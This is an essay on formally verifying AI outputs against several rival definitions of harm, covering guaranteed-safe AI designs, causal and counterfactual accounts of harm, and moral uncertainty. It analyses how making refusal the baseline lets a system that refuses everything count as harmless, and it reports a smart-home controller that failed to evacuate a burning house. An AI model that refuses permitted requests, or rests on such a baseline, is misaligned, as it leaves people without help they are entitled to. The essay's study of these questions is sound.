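# Verifying AI outputs against several rival definitions of harm

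## What is being verified, and where the doubt about harm enters

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to operating-system kernels, flight controllers and cryptographic software, whose requirements they can state exactly. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to AI systems. Before an output takes effect, a separate program would prove that the output does no harm, or that the probability of harm is below some threshold. Such a proof needs an exact definition of harm. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have written several, which give different answers in some cases.

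One response to the lack of an agreed definition of harm is to give the checking program several rival definitions. The program lets an output through only if it is harmless by all of them, or if a weighted combination of their verdicts stays within a limit. The weights come from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which is about how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is true.

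### The parts of a guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general design, which has three components.

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set has one member where the modeller trusts a single set of probabilities, and several where the modeller does not.
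- The **safety specification** is the mathematical statement of what the AI system may not bring about. Formally it is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions in the light of past observations) and a world model.
- The **verifier** is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number. If the result falls in a permissible range, the system has its guarantee, and the recorded result is a certificate.

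A verifier needs a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, it can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a program ever prints a certain string. To check that printing the string never leads to someone's injury, it needs a description of what people do with such output.

Some specifications are harder to write than others. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which can be specified without a general theory of harm. Specifying a chatbot that never gives harmful advice does require such a theory, and they point out that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed. An easily measured stand-in for harm may track harm in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises against the stand-in. Their appendix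 sketches a definition built on causal models, which they call just a starting point.

Official bodies have since taken up the design. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas but notes that verifiable world models remain hard to build. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, runs a £59m programme on the idea, which Dalrymple first directed. The programme has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had called off a planned machine-learning phase because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway. The revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, put that phase's funding at £18m and moved it into mathematical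 tools. The original hope was for an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks a timely consensus is less likely, and the programme has turned to cybersecurity first. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22m to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

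Engineers already know how to specify the security properties of software, so this work can go a long way without anyone defining harm. The question of how to define it remains, though. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she lists how to aggregate stakeholders' differing preferences about acceptable risk among the programme's open problems.

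### A house that would not evacuate

A small example shows how much depends on the specification. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart-home controller they built to reason by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine permits such an action only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and nothing bad is the means to something good.

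In the test scenario, it is dark and the house is on fire. The controller can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People leave and are then safe if the controller attempts an evacuation and they can see, which requires daylight or the lights to be on. The designers assigned +10 to people's safety and −1 to the lights being on, because of the electricity used. Doing both therefore totals +9, and the designers expected the controller to do both. It did not evacuate the house, because the principle ruled out a plan in which something bad, even something as trivial as the lights being on, was a causal means to the escape.

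Nothing had malfunctioned, and a proof that the controller never uses a bad effect as a means to a good one would have been correct. The same behaviour is plainly harmful under a definition that counts leaving people in a burning house as harming them. Dennis and Fisher do not present the case as a contest between two definitions of harm, but it can be read as one without changing the facts. The system's developers could not agree on a satisfactory repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards redescribing the case, with no change to the physical events, so that the electricity use is a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves are then no longer bad, and the evacuation becomes permissible.

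They take the case as evidence against the common safeguard of writing the ethical rules out explicitly and having the affected people sign them off. They argue that many people would have read these rules and missed the consequence. They therefore separate proving that the program follows its ethical theory from checking, against specific scenarios, that the theory was the right one to follow. In an earlier experiment, they had model-checked a robot governed by Asimov's three laws, covering every possible ranking of two or three available tasks. They established that the robot picked a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. This verified the implementation, but they acknowledge that it left open whether Asimov's ordering matched what the stakeholders valued.

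### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the definition

The designers of the smart home knew what would happen in the fire but had trouble deciding how to classify it. Where a verifier can help depends on whether the uncertainty is about what will happen or how to classify it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates doubt about facts alone with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not fully cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a full cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, while A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that either B or C would be better. She has no doubt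 that killing the patient would harm him. She just doesn't know which drug would do it, and a laboratory test on the two drugs would tell her.

In a guaranteed-safe design, factual doubt like Jill's belongs to the world model, and there is a lot of it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to an unsafe decision. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned models that permit formal analysis as a vision, with partial results so far. But a verifier can at least account for this doubt. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification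 relative to the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%.

The 90% is a probability that events will stay within the specification. It does not measure whether the specification describes harm correctly, and the designers could not learn which definition to use by observing more fires or skin complaints. Doubt about the definition enters at the second component, and a certificate issued under one definition does not reflect that doubt.

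The two kinds of doubt are connected in one respect, because the definition of harm determines which facts the world model has to supply. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. Checking this requires the model to predict what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Writing the specification this way also means choosing a baseline, the state of affairs with which an outcome is compared to decide whether someone was harmed. A definition with a different baseline would require the model to predict something else.

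### Credence in a definition

Doubt about harm is a kind of moral uncertainty, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define in *Moral Uncertainty* as uncertainty that stems from moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. In their example, Alice has £20, which would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets to protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether eating out is morally permissible.

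MacAskill and colleagues represent a person's confidence in each moral theory by a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, though they don't require people to have exact figures in their heads. Each theory assesses options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where the theories supply comparable numbers, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is calculated by multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adding the results. Jill did the same calculation with the possible effects of drugs instead of moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend other approaches for cases where no such sum is well defined, and other philosophers dispute whether this kind of doubt is a reason to hedge at all.

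Their "theories" need not be complete systems of ethics. Each can be a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A definition of harm is about as narrow, and the proposal examined here, unlike their work, replaces theories with definitions. This also changes the task somewhat. Alice has to find the best of her options, whereas a verifier only has to accept or reject an output, so it needs a limit rather than a maximum.

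### The strict rule and the weighted rule

Machine ethics researchers have usually committed to one theory. In the rule-based methods described in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the designers choose an ethical theory before they build the system, and the theory stays the same for as long as the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, because adequate specifications are so hard to formulate, it may be desirable to use several, or a probability distribution over them, although the formal definition in their appendix uses one specification at a time. The two rules that follow are constructed from separate literatures, with the definitions of harm taken from causal modelling, the credences from moral philosophy, the limits on risk from planning under uncertainty, and the proofs from formal verification.

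Suppose there are n candidate definitions of harm, D₁ to Dₙ. Each definition Dᵢ divides the possible outputs into a harmful set, Hᵢ, and a safe set, Sᵢ.

Under the **strict rule**, an output passes only if no candidate definition counts it as harmful. The forbidden outputs are the union of the harmful sets, H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ. An output outside this union is outside every Hᵢ, and therefore inside every safe set Sᵢ. The outputs that pass are thus the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, by one of De Morgan's laws.

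Under the **weighted rule**, each definition has a credence cᵢ, and the credences add up to 1. Let vᵢ(x) be 1 if output x is harmful by Dᵢ and 0 if it is not. The output passes if

c₁v₁(x) + c₂v₂(x) + … + cₙvₙ(x) ≤ λ

for some fixed limit λ. If exactly one of the candidates is the right definition, the sum on the left is simply the credence that x is harmful. A variant replaces the yes-or-no verdict vᵢ(x) with an amount of harm hᵢ(x), so that a grave harm by an unlikely definition can count for more than a scratch by a likely one. The variant works only if the amounts share a scale.

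In the burning house example, suppose the "means" definition counts an action as harmful if it uses something bad to achieve something good, and the "abandonment" definition counts it as harmful if people remain in the fire. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the credences in these definitions are 0.2 and 0.8 and that the limit is 0.3.

| Option | Means definition | Abandonment definition | Strict rule | Weighted sum | Weighted rule |
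|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | harmless | harmful | reject | 0.8 | reject |
| Lights only | harmless | harmful | reject | 0.8 | reject |
| Evacuation attempt in the dark | harmless | harmful | reject | 0.8 | reject |
| Lights and evacuation attempt | harmful | harmless | reject | 0.2 | pass |

Under the weighted rule, the people get out. The strict rule rejects all four options, including inaction, because no option is in both safe sets. The weighted rule's result depends on the numbers. With credences of 0.5 each, every option scores 0.5 and the weighted rule also rejects all four. If λ is 0 and every credence is above 0, the weighted rule on verdicts is the same as the strict rule.

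So far the example has assumed that the consequences are certain. When they are not, let pᵢ(x) be the probability, according to the world model, that x leads to harm as Dᵢ defines it. If the model offers several distributions, pᵢ(x) is the highest probability among them. The strict rule then requires each pᵢ(x) to be at most a small ε, and the weighted rule requires the credence-weighted sum of the pᵢ(x) to be at most λ. Doubt about the facts is thus represented by the probabilities pᵢ(x), and doubt about the definition of harm by the credences cᵢ. The largest pᵢ(x) and the weighted sum both lie between 0 and 1, so either rule can serve as a single safety specification in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues.

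The variant with amounts of harm would also need an upper limit on those amounts to qualify as a safety specification. Unbounded evaluations are excluded so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has no pressure to optimise further. But setting a limit for each definition of harm already means taking a view on how much harm under one definition equals a given amount under another.

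## The rival definitions of harm and how each judges an output

Both rules take the candidate definitions as given. Most definitions in the literature put a number on a person's welfare after an act and compare it with a second number. They differ in the second number, which could be her welfare had the act not happened, her welfare before the act, a level she could expect in the circumstances, or a minimum that holds for everyone.

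In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. "A Causal Analysis of Harm" (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him but argues that autonomous systems still need a formal definition because they lack the informal understanding of harm that guides people. The paper also notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

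### Worse off than without the act

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm.

A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the baseline, treatment 1 therefore harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

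Their measure of the harm that an action a does is the expected value of

max(0, U(ā) − U(a)),

where U(a) is the person's welfare after a, and U(ā) is what the same person's welfare would have been after a default action ā. Taking the maximum stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. They define benefit in the same way with the two terms swapped, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's gain in expected welfare over the default. If recovery scores 1 and death 0, this is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. A system that maximised expected welfare would be indifferent between the two treatments.

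This definition requires the world model to be a structural causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. Outcome statistics alone can't determine the 10%, because no clinical trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Where the equations are unknown, Richens and colleagues describe how to obtain upper bounds on the harm, which are enough for a verifier.

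Bradley rejected the counterfactual account because of what philosophers call the omission problem and the preemption problem. In his omission case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems merely to have failed to do him a favour. In his preemption case, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues give a military example of preemption, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. All the refugees would have died either way, but the drone still seems to have harmed them.

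Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the account. He points out that it compares what happened with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, and Robin may get nothing in that world either. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where he never makes up his mind. The golf clubs are different because Batman already intended to give them away. Here Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, though only a little. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin, and did so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so the change of mind harmed Robin as well. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful if they think it wrong. He answers the preemption problem by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. De Villiers-Botha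 (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this defence fails, and traces both problems to the account's supposed neutrality about what well-being consists of.

A verifier cannot look up the closest possible world, so someone has to specify the baseline. Richens and colleagues make the default action an input to the definition. In their version of the golf clubs case, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, so the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over. For preemption, they let the modeller exclude some causal paths. Suppose Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so. To find the direct harm Alice did, they remove her robbery but hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so he would have kept his clubs, and Alice therefore harmed him.

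### Causing an outcome below a default

Beckers and colleagues deal with both problems in a single definition. It adds a default utility d, a level of welfare an outcome must fall below to count as a harm, and uses a more elaborate test of causation.

Let X be the act, which actually takes the value x, and let O be the outcome, which is actually o. Then X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

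- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, such that if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values, the outcome would have been o′, which is incompatible with o.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would do the same work.

If u is the person's utility function, the act harms her if two further conditions hold:

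- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** For some alternative x′ and some outcome o′, X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

"Strict harm" also requires that u(o) ≤ u(o″) (H3), where o″ is the outcome x′ would have had with nothing held fixed.

AC2 solves the preemption problem. In the model of Batman's death, the cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is beating. It doesn't kill him, because he is already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball doesn't kill him and take away the heart attack, Batman survives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is that he is alive, it harmed him.

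H1 solves the omission problem. Robin isn't entitled to expect golf clubs, so the default is his welfare without them, and he doesn't fall below it. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him by keeping the clubs. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets them represent some disputes about harm, such as whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain, as disputes about the default.

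Other disputes are about which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's welfare is 0.5 after hitting the fence, and would have been 0 after hitting the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped injury. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been uninjured if it had not swerved, holding fixed the fact that it did not hit the other car. But it did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve it would have hit the other car and his welfare would have been 0. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have driven round the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle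 who is right.

Richens and colleagues think this definition counts too many cases as harm. In one of their counterexamples, a soldier is drowning and an officer must decide whether to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer makes the attempt, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. AC2 allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. Under the definition, the officer's inaction therefore harmed the soldier, even though he would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't change this result, because the soldier would have been exactly as badly off after a rescue attempt.

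The definition can also miss a harm. Alice steals money from Bob's credit card, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had before the theft, he doesn't fall below it, so by this definition the theft did not harm him. Richens et al. count the theft as a harm by excluding its effect on Bob's colleague.

These conditions judge an act after the outcome is known, whereas a verifier has to judge an output beforehand. It could apply them in each situation that the world model considers possible, and add up the probabilities of the situations where the output does harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take a similar approach. They set the amount of harm in a given situation at

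max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using whichever alternative makes this largest, and then average over situations. Suppose a customary tip is worth 0.2 to a waiter, and a customer has only enough cash for a tip worth 0.05. Giving all of it does no harm, because no better outcome was available. Giving a tip worth 0.01 does 0.04 of harm.

Beckers and colleagues apply this definition to the two treatments and get different figures from those of Richens and colleagues. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would otherwise have died of the disease. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because it fails to save 20% of patients, and 80% of those would have survived on treatment 2 if the effects of the treatments are independent. Richens and colleagues object that medicine normally measures harm against no treatment or a placebo, and that doctors wouldn't normally call a drug harmful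 because it is less effective than another for some patients. Beckers and colleagues reply that with no treatment as the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a rule that minimised harm would prefer withholding treatment to giving treatment 2, although treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%.

The objection applies directly to AI systems. If a refusal is the baseline, a system that refuses every request never does any harm.

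Checking the causal account can also be slow. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act harmed someone is DP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

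### Worse off than before

On the temporal account, as Lukas Meyer states it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, an agent harms someone only if he causes or allows her to be worse off later than she was before he acted.

Comparing a person's welfare before and after an event gives the intuitive answer in both of Bradley's cases. Batman was harmed, because he was alive and is now dead, and Robin was not, because he has as many golf clubs as he had before. The simplest version of this definition compares only the two levels of welfare and ignores what caused the change. It is also the easiest of these definitions to check, because the world model has to predict only what will happen, not what would have happened otherwise.

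The bare test works badly when a person's welfare was already changing. By this test, a doctor who slows an incurable disease has harmed the patient, because she is worse off than she was last month. Someone who halts a patient's recovery halfway does not count as harming her, provided she stays as well as she was just before the interruption. Restoring the requirement that the agent caused or allowed the decline might clear the doctor, but the verifier would then need a test of causation again. The bare test also can't classify bringing someone into existence in a terrible condition as harming her, since she had no earlier level of welfare.

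### Below a threshold, or worse off by either test

The counterfactual account has a similar difficulty with people who do not exist yet. Many large decisions affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. Meyer cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not have existed without it. Suppose a government uses up natural resources and leaves people poor a century later. If a different policy would have led to different people being born, it would not have made any of the poor people better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

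A threshold account avoids the comparison. As Unruh (2024) summarises it, a person suffers harm when she is worse off relative to some absolute threshold. Meyer's version also requires that the agent caused or allowed the person to be below the threshold, that she would not have been in that state if the agent had not interacted with her at all, and that the agent, if unable to avoid causing such harm, failed to minimise it. This allows Meyer to say that people a century from now can be victims of today's resource policy, even if they owe their existence to it.

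The threshold account misses harms to people who are well off. In Meyer's example, a thief takes a new convertible from the garage of a wealthy man, who remains far above any plausible threshold. The thief has plainly harmed him. Under the counterfactual account, this is harm because the theft left the man worse off than he would otherwise have been.

Meyer therefore considers a "disjunctive" notion, by which an act harms someone only if it meets either the counterfactual condition or the threshold condition. The convertible case meets the first condition and the resource policy meets the second. He leaves out the temporal test as superfluous because he thinks it applies wherever the counterfactual test does. The temporal and counterfactual tests can still give different answers about the same act, as in the case of the doctor who slows a disease. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's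 *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*, he adds that the disjunctive notion fits the normal understanding of harm and compensation in tort law, because the comparative test still sets the standard for a victim who remains above the threshold.

Meyer's definition is a partial philosophical precedent for taking the union of several harmful sets. He combines the tests into one definition because each covers cases that the other misses, not because he is unsure which is right. He also treats meeting at least one test as necessary for harm, but not sufficient. If he is right, a rule that forbade every act in the union would let no harmful act through but might block some harmless ones.

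### One account, many candidates

Each of these accounts becomes a candidate definition only when someone specifies its baseline, default or threshold, and different choices can reverse the verdict. Richens and colleagues describe two people who each fail to treat a patient, who then dies. One is a doctor whose guidelines require a particular treatment, so that treatment is the default and failing to give it causes expected harm. The other is a passing bystander with no duty of care, so the default is no treatment and the bystander causes none, even though the patient's prospects are the same in both cases.

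Changing the default utility in the causal account has a similar effect. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can prescribe a drug that keeps a patient's welfare at 0.5, or perform surgery that restores it to 1 but has a small probability p of killing her. With a default of 1, the drug does 0.5 of harm and the surgery's expected harm is p, so surgery does less harm. If she is used to life on the drug, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm, and the surgery's expected harm is 0.5p.

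Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which causal paths are included. Richens and colleagues compare a thief whose theft of $1 from Bob prevents a second thief from stealing $2 with a woman who shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but intuitively the thief harmed Bob and the woman did not harm the captive. They get these answers by excluding the effect on the second thief in the first case and including the effect on the torturers in the second. They conclude that there are different types of harm, and that the right one depends on the question. Beckers and colleagues worry that without a principled way to choose the paths, modellers can tailor the result.

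Under the counterfactual account, whether a deceptive output is harmful can depend on the baseline. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot which savings account to open. It falsely tells her that the best account is closed to new customers, so she opens the second-best. Her welfare is now 0.6, but it would have been 0.5 with no advice and 0.8 with a truthful answer. The lie does no harm and even benefits her if the baseline is silence, but it does 0.2 of harm if the baseline is a truthful answer. A developer who wanted to prevent manipulation would presumably choose the second baseline, or include both as separate candidates. Neither baseline would count a lie as harmful if it left her at 0.8, unless the measure of welfare gave some weight to not being deceived.

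### A patient and two possible outputs

An example with invented numbers makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a patient with a worsening condition asks a medical chatbot for advice. Her welfare is now 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It will fall to 0.3 if the chatbot refuses to answer and to 0.5 if it gives answer A. These are the chatbot's only options, and their consequences are certain.

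| Candidate definition | Refusal (welfare 0.3) | Answer A (welfare 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, with refusal as the baseline | harmless | harmless |
| Temporal, in its bare form | harmful | harmful |
| Causal, with a default of 0.4 | harmful | harmless |

Under the counterfactual account, answer A is harmless because it leaves the patient 0.2 better off than a refusal would. The refusal is also harmless, however badly the patient fares afterwards, because it is compared with itself.

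Under the temporal account, both outputs are harmful because 0.3 and 0.5 are below her present 0.6. This holds even though her condition was getting worse anyway and answer A is the best the chatbot can do for her.

Under the causal account, the refusal is harmful. It leaves her below the default of 0.4, which satisfies H1. Answering would have left her at 0.5, so refusing rather than answering caused the worse outcome, which satisfies H2. Answer A is harmless because 0.5 is above the default.

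The three definitions disagree about both outputs, and the strict rule would reject both. But some verdicts are more robust than others. In the causal row, any default above 0.3 gives the same result. Even with a default of 1, answer A would fail H2, because the only alternative is worse. A default of 0.3 or less would make both outputs harmless. A better option could also change the row. With a default of 0.6, answer A would be harmful if the chatbot could instead give an answer B that left the patient at 0.7.

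The results in the counterfactual row depend on treating refusal as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues instead define an act as counterfactually harmful if any available alternative would have been better for the person. The refusal is then harmful and answer A is not, as in the causal row.

A simple threshold of 0.4 would also give the same verdicts as the causal row. Meyer's fuller version might not, because it counts an output as harmful only if the patient would have been at or above the threshold had the chatbot not interacted with her at all. If refusing counts as not interacting, she would have been at 0.3 regardless, and the refusal did not harm her. But Meyer discusses a similar problem with lifeguards, whose absence can leave swimmers worse off, and suggests that taking on such a role is a way of interacting with the people it serves. If a hospital has told its patients to take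 their questions to the chatbot, the relevant comparison may be with a world where the hospital never introduced it. The patient might then have asked a nurse and ended up above 0.4, so the refusal could count as harmful.

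## Whether doubt about a definition is a reason to hedge

Three definitions of harm gave different results for the medical chatbot's two possible outputs. How a designer should respond depends on why there are several definitions. Perhaps one of them is right and nobody knows which. Perhaps "harm" is a vague word that each definition makes precise in a different way. Or perhaps people disagree about harm and no single definition is uniquely right.

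### What the set of definitions represents

If one definition is right, a designer can sensibly have credences, because there is a fact for them to be about. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) call combining such credences uncertainty aggregation. They distinguish it from value aggregation, which combines considerations that all matter, and from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. Applied to amounts of harm, their formula for uncertainty aggregation gives the sum in the weighted rule, averaged over the possible circumstances.

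If "harm" is vague, it is inappropriate to assign credences to the candidate definitions, because no hidden fact makes one of them the right one. Kit Fine developed the supervaluationist approach to vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On this approach, a vague word can be made precise in many ways, and those that respect its clear cases are admissible. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the candidate definitions are the admissible ways of making "harm" precise, then "this output is harmless" is true only if the output is harmless by every definition. This gives the strict rule without any credences.

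A designer could accept supervaluationism and still block only outputs that are harmful on every sharpening, letting borderline ones through. The strict rule, which blocks borderline outputs too, follows from supervaluationism only if a certificate must be a true statement that the output is harmless.

Fine also pointed out that logical relations can hold between borderline cases. In the medical example, neither output is clearly harmless, but every definition that counts answer A as harmful also counts the refusal as harmful. "If answer A is harmful, so is the refusal" is therefore true on all three definitions. The strict rule doesn't use this relation because it checks outputs one at a time.

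Vagueness explains some differences between the definitions better than others. Asking whether the default level of welfare should be 0.4 or 0.5 is much like asking how little hair makes a man bald. The bare temporal test is harder to treat as a sharpening of a vague word, because a sharpening has to get the clear cases right, and under this test a doctor who slows an incurable disease harms the patient. A designer who thought "harm" was vague would therefore discard the test, while one who was unsure which definition was right might keep it and give it a low credence.

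A disagreement about a definition may also have no right answer. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) discusses concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use people keep disputing with reasonable arguments that never settle the matter. Harm is not among these examples, and people use the word to condemn, whereas Gallie's concepts express approval. But disputes such as whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain look similar. If no definition is uniquely right, the weight on a definition can't be a credence that it is right, only the share of influence its supporters get. The strict rule then gives the supporters of every definition a veto, while the weighted rule gives them votes, so the designer has to ask which procedure is fair.

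In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) draw a related distinction between normative uncertainty, which concerns unknown features of an environment that an agent must learn to behave optimally, and normative indeterminacy, a lack of prior standards or consensus that leaves the specification itself incomplete. They argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, and that developers need ways for the people affected to object to a specification and get it changed.

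Baum and Slavkovik argue that aggregating people's views still leaves moral decisions to whoever designs the procedure, who must decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to weigh their views and which aggregation rule to use. Their example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Only leaving the photograph up is permissible if an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, but there may be no permissible option if any consideration against an option has a veto. They do accept some vetoes. Someone who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong may want her own phone to block such images, and overruling her by a vote of all users would violate her autonomy. By the same reasoning, a veto for one definition of harm is easier to justify when its supporters are the people the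 output affects.

### The case for hedging

Philosophers who argue about hedging mostly assume there is a right answer, and ask whether not knowing it changes what a person should do.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, opposes hedging but first sets out the case for it. Someone might be 90% sure that an act is morally required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and 10% sure that the act is deeply wrong. Defenders of hedging think she should hold back. For illustration, if a minor wrong counts as 1 and a deep wrong as 100, acting has an expected wrong of 10 and holding back has one of 0.9. Homeowners reason like this when they buy fire insurance despite believing their houses won't burn down. And if the act did turn out to be deeply wrong, its victim would hardly accept the excuse that the agent had thought it was probably required.

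MacAskill and colleagues likewise think that people should treat moral and factual uncertainty analogously. They argue that people should be uncertain about ethics because it is difficult, well-informed people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run the same test on moral beliefs, but MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to expect people to be less overconfident about them. So a designer who feels sure that one definition of harm is correct should presumably be less sure.

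The philosopher D. Moller gives an example closer to a verifier's task. Weatherson (2014) quotes it in *Running Risks Morally* before rejecting the moral Moller draws. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can carry out some research by plan A or plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee think B is permissible, but four think A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Most people would think this very bad. A designer would be in much the same position if one output were harmless under all ten candidate definitions and a slightly more convenient alternative were seriously harmful under four of them.

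### The externalist objection

Normative externalists hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her beliefs or doubts about them.

Harman uses cases of blame to argue that a person's moral beliefs don't determine what she should do, whether she is certain of them or only partly confident. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. She is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs worked the same way, someone who was certain of a false morality would also be blameless for acting on it. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, since he knows that he is killing innocent people. On Harman's alternative, "actualism",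 a person should respond to her beliefs about the non-moral facts in the way the true morality requires. Her moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about those facts.

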